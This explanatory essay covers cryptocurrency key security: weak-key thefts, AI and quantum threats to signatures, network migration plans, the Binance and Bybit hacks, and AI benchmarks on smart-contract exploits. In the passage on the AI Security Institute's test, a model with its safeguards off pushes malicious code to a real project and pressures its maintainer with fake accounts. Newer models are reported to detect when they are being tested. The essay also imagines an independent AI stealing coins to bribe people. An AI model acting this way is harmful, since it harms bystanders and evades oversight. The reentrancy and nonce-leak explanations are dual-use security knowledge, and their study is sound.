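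The largest known loss from weak keys was at LuBian, a Chinese bitcoin-mining business. In December 2020 somebody took about 127,000 bitcoin from its wallets, then worth around $3.5 billion. The theft became public only when Arkham, a blockchain analysis company, described it in August 2025. The keys looked like any other 256-bit numbers, but LuBian's software had generated them from only 32 bits of randomness, which allows about 4.3 billion starting values. An attacker who tried a million a second would get through all of them in 72 minutes, without needing any flaw in the curve.

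In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn filed a civil forfeiture case for 127,271 bitcoin, by then worth about $15 billion. They described the coins as proceeds of fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. Analysts matched them to the coins that had left LuBian. The government already controlled the coins, but its complaint did not explain how it had obtained the keys. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency later accused the United States of carrying out the original theft.

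An AI doesn't need new mathematics to find more cases like these. It can read the code of an old wallet program, look for a poor source of random numbers, and generate every key the program could have produced. Claude has already found flaws in cryptographic software, which Anthropic traced to programmers' mistakes and not to the algorithms. This suggests that current models are well suited to finding such mistakes in wallet code. Correcting the program does not strengthen the keys it has already made, so their owners have to generate new keys and move their coins before someone else takes them.

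## Can holders change their cryptography before it is broken?

A thief needs a public key to compute the matching private key, and an attack on elliptic curves doesn't break the hash that hides most unused public keys. Many holders can therefore protect their coins today by keeping their public keys off the ledger. This protection is temporary, and lasting protection requires a new signature scheme, which the network must agree on and each owner must then adopt.

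### Which coins are exposed

A coin is exposed when its public key is already on the ledger, because an attacker can then spend years trying to derive the private key. All coins in Taproot, the 2021 format, are exposed in this way, as are the earliest coins, including Satoshi Nakamoto's. Reusing an address also exposes coins. When Alice spends from an address that hides her public key behind a hash, she reveals the key, so the hash no longer protects any coins she leaves there or later receives there.

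Even a coin whose public key is hidden behind a hash is exposed briefly when its owner spends it. When Alice pays Bob, her message contains her public key, and it waits about ten minutes for a block, or longer if the fee is low. A thief who found *k* in that time could sign a rival payment to himself and offer miners a higher fee. The data centre imagined earlier could do about 2⁵⁹ steps in ten minutes and 2⁷⁵ in a year. If an attack took 2⁷⁰ steps, the data centre could empty one exposed address every two weeks, but it would be too slow to steal a coin behind a hash while its owner was spending it.

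Published counts of exposed bitcoin range from 2 million to 7 million. Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* gives 6.04 million, or 30 per cent of all bitcoin: 1.92 million in formats that reveal the public key and 4.12 million at reused addresses. Presidio Bitcoin's *Bitcoin's Quantum Readiness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, including about 4.5 million from reuse, based on data from June 2025. The highest count, 7.16 million, is from a census by a researcher called duncan0k. *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures a priority* reports it, citing a developers' newsletter. All three counts include 1.9 to 2 million coins exposed by their format, so the totals differ mainly in what they count as reuse.

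Standard Chartered's figure of 2 million coins is the part of Presidio's total that the bank considers hard to fix. According to The Block's *Standard Chartered halves bitcoin price targets through 2030* (2026), the bank's analyst Geoffrey Kendrick excluded 4.5 million coins because a few large custodians hold most of them and can move them fairly easily. The remaining 2 million include 1.1 million attributed to Satoshi.

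That is probably too optimistic. Presidio's 4.5 million covers all reused addresses, whoever owns them, and Glassnode could link only about 1.66 million of its 4.12 million to exchanges. Funds and brokers hold some of the other 2.5 million, but much of it may belong to individuals whom nobody can contact.

How many of an exchange's coins are exposed depends on its habits. Glassnode found that 85 per cent of Binance's identified coins were exposed, compared with all of Bitfinex's and only 5 per cent of Coinbase's. The US, British and Salvadoran governments had none exposed. Any exchange could fix this without waiting for new cryptography, yet the protected share of exchange coins has fallen from about 55 per cent in 2018 to 45 per cent.

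### Bunker mode

On 3 December Justin Drake urged custodians to put their cold storage into "bunker mode", in a message quoted in The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026). He advised them to move whatever is left in an address to a fresh one each time they spend from it, and to guard public keys almost as carefully as private keys, because an employee could leak them. He suggested finishing within 8 to 12 weeks, since freely downloadable AI models are only months behind the unreleased ones. He told anyone with less than $10 million to do nothing.

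Drake said he was guessing that AI had found a better attack on Bitcoin's curve, one that runs on ordinary computers. One possibility he gave would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. The imagined data centre would then need about 1,200 years to break each key. At two dollars an hour for each graphics card, that would cost several trillion dollars, while all the bitcoin in existence is worth about one trillion. An attack with custom-built chips would be far cheaper, so an address holding a very large amount of bitcoin might eventually be worth attacking, but Alice's would not.

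He also wrote that Binance keeps "hundreds of billions of dollars" in two exposed addresses. That can't be right, because all the exchange coins that Glassnode counts as exposed through reuse were worth about $85 billion at that week's price.

When others discussed emergency moves, Vitalik Buterin replied that he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. An owner who moves coins in a hurry can lose the new key, copy the wrong address or trust a scammer offering to help. People already lose coins in these ways, whereas the attack is still speculative. If Alice's coins are protected by a hash at an address she has never spent from, she gains nothing by moving them to another such address. Binance has much more to gain from moving its coins, and it has professional staff to do the work.

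Buterin's warning matters even more on Ethereum, where people usually keep one address for years. He told Bloomberg that they may have forgotten about tokens, investments and permissions at that address.

Fresh addresses stop helping if an attack becomes fast enough to finish while a payment is waiting. Owners could then send payments privately to a miner, but they would have to rely on the miner's honesty. Presidio Bitcoin describes a way to protect a payment with a hash puzzle under Bitcoin's present rules, but solving the puzzle costs $75 to $200 in computing per payment. On 1 December, the custody-technology company Fireblocks released unaudited research code for another format that needs no rule change, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These methods are for emergencies, since they are too expensive or untested for everyday use.

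### Choosing a new signature

Of the two main candidates to replace elliptic-curve signatures, hash-based signatures are easier to understand. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, Alice picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, she hashes it to get 256 bits. For each bit, she reveals the left number of the matching pair if the bit is 0 and the right number if it is 1. Anyone can hash the numbers she reveals and compare the results with her published list. To sign a different message, a forger would need numbers she has kept secret, and would have to reverse the hash to get them.

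Alice can use such a key only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers. Practical schemes combine many one-time keys under one short public key, which makes the signatures long. Some schemes shorten the signatures by having the wallet record which one-time keys it has used, but if that record is wrong, the wallet could reuse a key and let a thief forge a payment.

Lattice-based signatures are shorter, partly because the lattices in the standard schemes have extra structure. An attacker may also be able to exploit that structure.

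Alice has to publish both her key and her signature when she spends, so developers in the mailing-list discussion *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future* compare schemes by the combined size of the two. Most of the sizes below come from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the simplest payments would fit in a Bitcoin block under today's limit.

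| Scheme | Relies on | Key and signature | Payments per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr (in use) | Elliptic curve | 96 bytes | 9,000 |
| FN-DSA-512 (Falcon) | Structured lattice | 1,563 bytes | 2,000 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattice | 3,732 bytes | 1,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash function | 7,888 bytes | 500 |
| SHRINCS (research design) | Hash function, and a wallet that keeps count | About 350 bytes at best | 5,000 at best |

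Switching everyone to SLH-DSA would cut Bitcoin's capacity to about one-eighteenth, and owners would have to outbid each other for the remaining space. Signing with SLH-DSA also takes about 14,000 times as much computation as signing with ML-DSA, which is a burden for small offline devices. SHRINCS avoids most of this overhead while the wallet's records are intact, but uses a longer signature if they are lost.

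The lattice result that Anthropic published in November strengthens the case for hash-based signatures, especially for coins, although it doesn't break any scheme in the table. A website can change its signatures again in five years if people lose confidence in lattices, but a coin may lie untouched for thirty years, and its owner may not be following the news. Bitcoin already depends on hash functions, so hash-based signatures add no new mathematical assumption. HAWK, the lattice scheme that Claude weakened in the summer, looked attractive partly because its signatures took only 555 bytes.

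Drake said the lattice result supports the cautious approach of Bitcoin and Ethereum, according to COINTURK's *Ethereum Foundation, AI tehdidine karşı ağ geçişini hızlandırabilir*. Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, thinks Bitcoin will very likely end up using SLH-DSA or SHRINCS, CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Push Gets January Target* reported.

Owners could also hedge against a break in one signature scheme. *Algorithm Agility for Bitcoin*, another mailing-list proposal, would let one address accept either of two schemes, with both public keys hidden until use. If someone broke one scheme, the owner would spend with the other, but this works only if the owner has never revealed the public key for the broken scheme.

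### What each network plans

Bitcoin has two draft proposals for changing its cryptography, but no date for adopting either. BIP 360, from December 2024, describes an address format that is much like Taproot but keeps public keys hidden. It would not protect payments waiting to be included in a block, and holders would still have to move coins already in Taproot addresses. BIP 361, which was assigned its number in February 2026, would phase out the old signatures.

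Nine Bitcoin developers promised on 3 December to draft a fuller set of proposals by the end of January 2027. The proposals would cover a signature scheme, how it fits into Bitcoin's payment rules, and at least one new address format. The developers said they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information, according to Coin Insider's *Nine Bitcoin Developers Make Post-Quantum Signatures Top Priority, Target January 2027 Proposals*.

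Taproot took almost four years to go from first proposal to use. At that pace, Bitcoin would have new signatures in late 2030. Presidio describes an emergency plan from the research group Chaincode Labs that would have them working six or seven months after an alarm. If developers treated the January drafts as the alarm, the signatures would be working by the summer of 2027. Presidio suggests using milestones in quantum hardware as alarms, and outsiders can often see those coming, but a new method for ordinary computers might give no warning.

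Ethereum's developers agree more on the direction of the move to new cryptography than on its deadline. The Ethereum Foundation's internal deadline is December 2029, Drake proposes December 2028, and the research group Ethlabs wants 2027, according to The Block's *'Big comms failure'* (2026). A proposed new payment type, EIP-8141, would let holders choose the signature scheme for each account. Ethlabs has withdrawn an anti-censorship feature from the next upgrade to make time for this work. Buterin told Bloomberg he expects that sometime in 2027 keeping the old cryptography will become riskier than adopting newer, less-tested schemes.

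Ripple, the company most closely associated with the XRP Ledger, has moved its target for making the ledger quantum-safe from 2028 to 2027. The Block's *Ripple CEO says firm 'moving faster' to make XRP 'quantum-safe'* (2026) reports that account holders can already change keys without changing addresses. For now they can only exchange one elliptic-curve key for another, which is similar to bunker mode but without moving funds to a new address. CryptoPotato's *Ripple CEO Brad Garlinghouse Makes Quantum Resistance Top Priority for XRP* reports that operators had moved 2 of the 21 keys that run the ledger to ML-DSA on a test network. ML-DSA is one of the standards whose foundations the November result called into question, though the test network also runs the hash-based SLH-DSA.

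Solana's developers at the company Anza plan an even easier route for owners, a registry where a wallet can record backup keys under several signature schemes without moving its coins. Coin Insider's *Anza Targets March 2027 for Post-Quantum Asset Protection on Solana* gives 31 March 2027 as the target. Owners must register before anyone breaks the old signatures, because afterwards a thief could register their own keys instead.

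Monero, a currency designed for privacy, has a harder problem because it hides payment amounts with elliptic-curve cryptography. Someone who broke this cryptography could steal existing coins and also create new ones without anyone noticing. Monero's FCMP++ upgrade, designed to hide spenders better, still uses elliptic curves, so replacing them would take a further upgrade.

### How long the move would take

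Once Bitcoin supports new signatures, owners will have to move each coin in a transaction. Presidio Bitcoin calculates that a block has room for about 5,900 such moves. In May 2025 the ledger contained 173 million unspent outputs, the separate sums that make up people's holdings. Moving them all would fill about 29,400 blocks, which would take 204 days if there were no other transactions and more than two years if the migration got a quarter of the space.

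Nearly half of those outputs held less than 1,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or about 50 cents at December's price, and many will never be worth the fee to move them. About 5.3 million outputs held 98 per cent of the money. Their owners could move them in 6 days if they used all the space in every block, or in 25 days if they used a quarter of it. The longer new signatures would hardly slow the move, because owners would sign it with their old keys and need the new signatures only when they next spent the money.

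Getting owners to act will take longer. Kendrick expects them to need two or three years, and a few will miss any deadline because they are ill, in prison or unaware of it.

Bank customers don't have to do anything comparable. If the cryptography failed, Alice's bank could suspend online access, replace the broken system and ask her to come in with her passport. Her money would be safe even if she did nothing in the meantime. The quantum-computing specialist Robert Sutor told Bloomberg that banks can take a decade to replace cryptographic protocols, but a bank has other ways to tell Alice from a thief. Bitcoin relies only on the signature, so if a thief can compute her private key, the network cannot distinguish his transactions from hers.

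### Coins that never move

The network must therefore decide what to do about coins whose owners don't move them in time. Presidio counts 1.72 million presumed-lost coins in the oldest format. Satoshi's 1.1 million alone were worth about $56 billion in early December. If an independent AI broke the curve first, it could take those coins and use them to hire people, buy computers or bribe key-holders.

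One option is to leave the rules unchanged. Supporters argue that a valid signature has always been enough to spend a bitcoin, and that no majority should be able to cancel someone's coins because they haven't moved for too long. Some apparently lost coins also have living owners, who would lose them in a freeze just as they would in a theft.

*A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (Lopp, 2025) argues for announcing a date after which the old signatures stop working, so that owners know they must upgrade or lose access. Lopp's earlier essay, *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin*, argues that an attacker would do better to go down the list of the richest addresses and pick those with exposed keys, so Satoshi-era coins are not the only ones at stake.

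Pieter Wuille, one of the nine developers who made the January promise, describes freezing coins as confiscation in *The limitations of cryptographic agility in Bitcoin* (2026) and says the result would probably not interest him personally. He still thinks freezing is inevitable if the threat is severe enough, because a ledger that kept accepting insecure signatures would be worthless.

The case for a freeze is convincing if anyone with a data centre can break a key in an afternoon. It is much weaker if breaking a key takes 2⁸⁵ steps, because a freeze would take coins from absent owners to prevent thefts that hardly anyone could carry out. The right choice depends on how much computation the attack needs, which the laboratories have not published.

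A freeze could still let most owners recover their coins. A wallet makes its private keys by hashing the owner's list of words, so a thief who computes a key can't work back to the words. The owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show knowledge of the words without revealing them. The oldest coins predate such lists, so their owners, including Satoshi if alive, would have to put a hashed proof of ownership on the ledger before thieves can compute private keys.

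*Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures a priority* summarises a dilemma raised by the developer Tadge Dryja. If the network accepts only a wallet's original seed words as proof of ownership, owners who never had any lose their coins. If it also accepts less sensitive secrets, such as the master public key from which a wallet derives its addresses, anyone who has seen those secrets could steal some of the coins.

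A compromise called Hourglass would allow only one of the oldest outputs to move in each block. Thieves could then take about 50 bitcoin every ten minutes and would need at least eight months to empty all of these outputs. This would reduce the effect on the price, but the thieves would still get the coins.

If the two sides can't agree, Bitcoin may split into two versions, and Presidio expects the market to decide which one keeps the name. They may also disagree about whether thefts have begun. On 3 December, 300 bitcoin from early mining moved for the first time in nearly 17 years. Traders saw this as a bad sign, but Kendrick thought the owner was upgrading to safer storage. According to The Block, nobody knows why the coins moved.

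## Could an AI break into the computers that hold or use the keys?

A computer has to use the private key to sign a payment, so a thief who controls that computer can either copy the key or make the computer sign a payment to him.

A thief who copies Alice's key can use it from anywhere, and it never expires. He can wait for her savings to grow, and she can stop him only by moving her coins to a new key before he acts. A thief who can only make her device sign has to hurry, because he loses that power when she disconnects or cleans the device. But he can misuse the key this way even if it sits inside a chip built never to release it. For example, malicious software on Alice's laptop could replace Bob's address with the thief's just before her wallet signs. The network would accept the payment because the signature is valid, even though the key stayed secret.

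The two largest thefts of cryptographic money so far both appear to have used the second method.

### How thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, keeps some of its customers' coins in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, because people withdraw money at all hours. A program called a signing service, rather than an employee, checks each withdrawal request against the company's rules and signs it. Crypto Valley Journal points out that anyone who controls that service doesn't need a key to move the coins.

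Binance published its first incident report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team who was looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security staff noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the thieves had already learned what his job was and who worked with him.

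In September they used a fake job interview to get malicious software onto another engineer's work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the man they had first reached in June, and his computer held a digital pass for starting new programs inside Binance's systems.

The thieves also tested a program for emptying Ethereum wallets on two wallets, then tried the final version on a third about four hours before the theft. On the evening of 29 October they used the stolen pass to run a script against the signing service. In the first four minutes, they took 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, from five wallets. About ten minutes later they took 18,270 bitcoin, worth $1.47 billion, from a single wallet. The largest transaction, on Ethereum, took about $2.5 billion. Most of the money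 was gone in about 20 minutes.

Binance said the next day that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs also thinks the thieves controlled the signing system. Its main reason, given in International Business Times' *Binance Hack Explained*, is that the thieves got valid signatures from wallets on ten ledgers, with different types of key, within about half an hour. But someone who had copied all the keys could have done the same. The way the thieves emptied the main Ethereum wallet is stronger evidence that they controlled the signing system.

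Since May 2025, the owner of an ordinary Ethereum wallet has been able to sign an authorisation that lets a smart contract act for the wallet. The authorisation names the contract but doesn't limit how much it can spend or whom it can pay. It also includes a number that must match the wallet's transaction counter. Binance's wallet was paying out so often that the thieves couldn't predict the counter, so they obtained authorisations for 50 consecutive values, one of which matched. Someone who held the key could have signed a new authorisation whenever one failed, and TRM Labs interprets the batch as a sign that the thieves had access for a limited time or had to send requests through another system.

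That one authorisation gave the thieves lasting control of the wallet. Their contract kept taking new deposits without further signatures until Binance cancelled the authorisation almost four hours later. The contract had only about 130 lines of code. Simone Imbrescia of the security firm Immunefi told The Block that the hard part is sometimes getting access to a system powerful enough to make such simple code devastating.

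Binance described the malicious software in the September attack as "0-day malware", which suggests that nobody could have been ready for it. The security analyst Will Dormann rejected the term, saying the thieves had persuaded two employees to run malicious programs that the company's protective software failed to recognise. Such a failure is much more ordinary and should worry other exchanges more. Binance says it has since closed the entry points and rebuilt the affected systems. It has hired outside firms to audit the systems but has not said when the audits will finish, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026).

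Binance replaced its customers' coins from its own funds. The Block's *Binance*, an analysis favourable to the exchange, estimates the loss at about 4.4 per cent of its holdings. If Alice had kept her bitcoin there, she would have had to wait to withdraw it but would have lost nothing. The cryptography did not stop the theft, so she would have kept her money only because Binance could afford to replace it. Customers of the exchange Mt. Gox fared worse in 2014, when it lost most of its bitcoin and closed.

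### Bybit's signers approved the theft themselves

The previous record was the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit had protected this money more carefully, by keeping the coins in a cold wallet and requiring several people to approve each payment on separate devices.

The thieves broke into a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit's staff used to prepare and approve payments. From there they changed Safe's website so that it behaved normally except when Bybit was about to make a transaction. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, they were approving a request that gave the thieves control of the smart contract holding the coins.

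The signers could have discovered the deception on the devices that held the keys, but they approved the transaction without checking its full details there, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Requiring several signers protects against one dishonest or careless person, but it gives much less protection if they all rely on the same website to see what they are signing.

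Bybit could have lost the money even if its own computers had been perfectly secure. The security firm Sygnia found no sign of a break-in on them, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Bybit finished its own review in November 2026 but is keeping the full findings private because it says more technical detail could help attackers.

### What part did AI play?

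The FBI attributes both thefts to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies involvement in the Binance theft. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI carried out either theft on its own.

AI may well have helped. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs thinks new techniques in the group's recent thefts suggest that it uses AI heavily, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. He is inferring this from the methods, and ordinary automation can look much the same from outside. After the Binance theft, for example, the thieves or their launderers made about 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought this was probably automation under human supervision and not the work of an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

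There is firmer evidence that the victim's own use of AI helped the thieves. They got their first opening when an engineer searched for an AI coding tool, and an internal AI tool helped them spread to other computers. Companies give such tools access to code, files and other machines to make them useful, so a thief who takes control of one may get the same access.

The Binance case also shows how a more capable AI could target more people. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's co-founder, said the attackers targeted hundreds of employees and systems but compromised only a few. Experts told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. A group that small has to choose its victims carefully, and it looks for very large sums. An independent AI running thousands of copies could study every employee of every exchange at once. It could also target people like Alice, whose savings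 would not repay a skilled hacker for a month's work.

### How good is AI at breaking into computers?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

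Even an AI that can only exploit known flaws is dangerous. When a company publishes a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw it fixed. If an AI can quickly turn that into a working attack, everyone who hasn't installed the update is at risk. Updating her wallet and phone once a month may have kept Alice safe in the past, but against such an AI she may have only hours to install each update.

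A test that July gave some idea of how a model might behave with internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was running a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, whose usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says this did no harm.

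The institute described its follow-up tests in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

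The model had been set a hacking task and was not trying to steal money. But the thieves at Binance and Bybit also began by slipping malicious code into other people's software. A wallet program typically includes code from many outside projects, some maintained by one unpaid volunteer, and Alice has no practical way to check them all.

### Stealing from a smart contract without a key

A mistake in a smart contract's rules can let a thief take its coins without breaking into anything.

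Suppose a contract holds 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, for many depositors. When someone asks to withdraw, the contract

1. checks that the person's balance is large enough;
2. sends the money;
3. reduces the balance.

A thief uses his own small program to deposit 10 ether in a contract and then requests it back. On Ethereum, sending money to a program can set it running, and the thief's program responds to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The contract hasn't yet updated its records, which still show a balance of 10 ether, so it sends 10 more. After about a hundred rounds, the contract is empty. Updating the records before sending the money would have prevented the theft. The attack on The DAO in 2016 exploited a mistake of this kind.

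The network's computers ran the program exactly as its author wrote it, and the thief signed only with his own key.

Smart contracts suit an AI attacker in other ways too. Anyone can read the program on the ledger, though sometimes only in a form meant for machines. An attacker can copy the whole ledger to a private computer and practise attacks there as often as it likes without alerting anyone. It may not need money to start with, because some contracts lend millions of dollars without collateral on condition that the borrower repays within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

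Researchers use the same kind of private copy to test AI models safely. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced SCONE-bench, a set of 405 real contracts that thieves attacked between 2020 and 2025. A model had an hour to find an attack that left it with more money than it started with. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550 million in the simulation.

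The models may have read about some of those thefts during training. Anthropic therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves attacked after March 2025, too late to appear in the newest models' training data. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke 19 of them, worth $4.6 million.

Anthropic then gave two of the models 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, which would have brought in $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so a thief would have made an average profit of only $109 per flaw. But Anthropic also found that the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack had fallen by about 70 per cent over four generations of Claude. If the cost of GPT-5's search fell as much, the average profit would rise to about $1,300 per flaw.

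OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released another test, EVMbench, in February 2026. It uses about 120 serious flaws that human auditors had found in 40 reviews. On the part that requires a working attack, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, which was about six months older. On the part that requires finding the flaws, the best model found only 46 per cent of them.

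These scores may have been too high. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) pointed out that the audits were public before the models were released, so the models could have seen the answers. It tested AI agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models were released. The best agent detected about 65 per cent of the flaws, but no agent completed an attack in 110 attempts.

| Test | What the models faced | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
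|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all contracts | 405 past thefts | 207 | $550 million |
| SCONE-bench, recent contracts | 34 past thefts | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Anthropic's search for new flaws | 2,849 live contracts | 2 | $3,694 |
| EVMbench, GPT-5.3-Codex | Flaws from past audits | 72 per cent | Not comparable |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* | 22 recent thefts, 110 attempts | 0 | None |

It is hard to reconcile 19 successes out of 34 in one test with none out of 110 in the other, when both tried to exclude thefts that the models could have read about. The gap may be partly because Anthropic counted a contract as broken if any of three models succeeded. The thefts may also have differed in difficulty. Anyone quoting a success rate for AI on smart contracts should therefore say which test it comes from.

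All of these models are now old, and the failed attempts came before Claude Mythos Preview. The agents failed at exploiting flaws, the skill in which Epoch AI later found the clearest improvement, so the zero is weak evidence that newer models would fail too.

Together, the 207 simulated attacks on SCONE-bench, drawn from more than five years of real thefts, took less than a tenth of what the Binance thieves took in one evening. An AI looking for the most money would do better to break into a large company.

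### Why speed pays

A bank may have days to reverse a fraudulent transfer, but on most cryptocurrency ledgers a theft is final within minutes. So a thief doesn't have to stay undetected for long, as long as the transfer becomes final before anyone can stop it.

At Binance, stablecoin issuers began freezing the stolen funds about an hour after the first withdrawals. They and other companies eventually froze nearly half of the funds, but in that first hour the thieves exchanged about $786 million in stablecoins for other assets. On some trades they accepted prices 12 to 26 per cent below the market's, which suggests they expected to lose the stablecoins if they waited.

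Speed also matters because attackers compete with each other. Four days after Anthropic's models found one of the two new flaws, someone else independently used it to steal about $1,000. When many people can search the same public programs with similar tools, whoever finds a mistake first can take all the money, so they have a strong reason to attack at once rather than tell the owner and wait.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

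People who build wallets and contracts can use the same AI models as thieves, and they can have an AI check a contract before it holds any money to steal. At GPT-5's price, a first check costs about as much as a cup of coffee. The audit firm Zellic wrote in its October 2025 newsletter that human audit firms often charge thousands of dollars for even a small review.

The auditing firm Zellic said some of its competitors were already worse at finding bugs than the best AI models. By its count, about 70 per cent of the bugs found in more than 1,000 audits were coding mistakes, which models were good at catching. Models had more trouble with design errors, where the program does what its author intended but the plan itself was flawed. Zellic was building an AI auditing tool, so it had a commercial interest in these claims. Models have improved since then, but a cheap AI check probably still misses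 a larger share of design errors than of coding mistakes.

Once a contract is in use, searching it for flaws pays thieves better than honest researchers. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) estimates that if one contract in a thousand has a flaw, searching becomes profitable for a thief when a flaw is worth $6,000, but for an honest researcher only when it is worth $60,000. This is because the thief takes all the money, while the researcher gets a reward of perhaps a tenth of it. Many contracts fall between the two figures, and only thieves have a financial reason to examine them. The contracts' owners could change this by paying for checks themselves or offering larger rewards.

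Formal verification, the mathematical proof that Peterson and colleagues favour, protects better than searching for bugs. A developer writes down a rule, such as "nobody can withdraw more than they deposited", and a computer checks a proof that the program always obeys it. The faulty contract above would fail this test immediately. AI can write much of the proof, which used to be the laborious part.

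The proof shows only that the program follows the rule the developer wrote. If the developer forgot to write a rule about who may replace the program, an attacker could still replace it. Even a perfect proof of the contract would not have saved Bybit's money, because the contract allowed the authorised signers to hand over control, and they did. To prevent the theft, somebody would also have had to verify Safe's website, the signers' browsers and the developer's computer, which involve millions of lines of code that changes every week.

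Defenders have the best chance with small programs. A device that only shows and signs payments might need just tens of thousands of lines of code. Developers could have AI models search every line for years, and might eventually find every flaw. They will never manage that for a laptop that runs a web browser, a chat program and an AI assistant.

Giving defenders early access to the best models also helps. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before thieves had a comparable model. This can work well against thieves who have to wait for a public release, but an independent AI could itself be an unreleased model.

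### Which holdings can be repaired?

Large exchanges have the most to gain from AI-assisted defence because they have money, professional staff and control over their own signing systems. They can also limit the damage with simple rules, such as a cap on how much a hot wallet can send in an hour. TRM Labs recommends using separate signing systems for different ledgers and sounding an alarm if anyone requests many authorisations at once. Either measure might have made the Binance theft much smaller. Exchanges will still need hot wallets as long as customers expect to withdraw money at any hour.

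Alice depends on other people to repair her wallet. If she uses a popular program whose developers check it with AI and fix mistakes quickly, she gets those fixes by installing each update. But an update is also new code from outside, and the engineer at Binance got into trouble by installing what he thought was ordinary software. If Alice waits to update, old flaws stay open, but if she updates at once, she may install a tampered version before anyone has noticed it. She can reduce the risk of tampering by getting updates only from the developer and letting her device check their signatures, but this doesn't protect her if thieves have broken into the developer's computer, as they did at Safe.

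If her wallet's developers have gone out of business, nobody will fix mistakes in its code. An AI can still search the code for them, so she should move her coins to another wallet while she can.

Some smart contracts let their developers replace the code, so they can correct a mistake in minutes. But anyone who steals the developers' keys can also replace the code, with a version that sends all the money to the thief. Other contracts can't be changed. That protects depositors from dishonest or careless developers, but a flaw discovered after ten years can't be fixed.

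If people who discover a flaw in a permanent contract warn the public, depositors can withdraw, but thieves also learn where to look. The discoverers could instead use the flaw to take the coins and return them to their owners, as well-meaning hackers have done before. But while an ordinary rescue transaction waits to be added to a block, a thief's program can copy it, substitute the thief's address and offer a higher fee.

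## How much do offline storage, shared keys and delays help?

Exchanges need hot wallets, but Alice rarely spends her savings, so she can accept slower access to them. She can keep her key offline, require several keys for each payment, or delay payments long enough for her to cancel them. All of these make theft harder, but most also create new ways for Alice to lose access to her own money.

### Keys that stay offline

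A hardware wallet is a small device that generates a private key, stores it and signs with it, so the key never has to be on a computer that also runs a browser. To pay Bob from one, Alice

1. prepares the payment on her laptop, without a signature;
2. passes it to the device by cable, memory card or camera;
3. checks the address and amount on the device's own screen;
4. presses a button to sign, and passes the signed payment back to the laptop, which sends it to the network.

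The key stays in the device, but the device sends and receives information every time the owner spends. Phishing and tampered built-in software still extract keys once a device is connected to an online computer, according to *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025).

Most of the protection comes from step 3. Malicious software on the laptop can't change what the device shows, but it can change the address in Bob's email before Alice copies it. The device then displays the thief's address, which matches the one on the laptop, and she approves it. To catch this, she has to get Bob's address another way, such as asking him in person.

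She also has to trust the device, because even one that has never been online can leak its key through its signatures. In the formula *s* = *r* + *ek*, anyone can read *s* from the ledger and work out *e*. If tampered software in the device generates an *r* that the thief can predict, he can compute *k* = (*s* − *r*)/*e*, even though the payment looked normal and reached Bob. Some wallets prevent this by having the laptop supply part of the randomness in *r* and check that the device used it, so the thief would have to control both machines.

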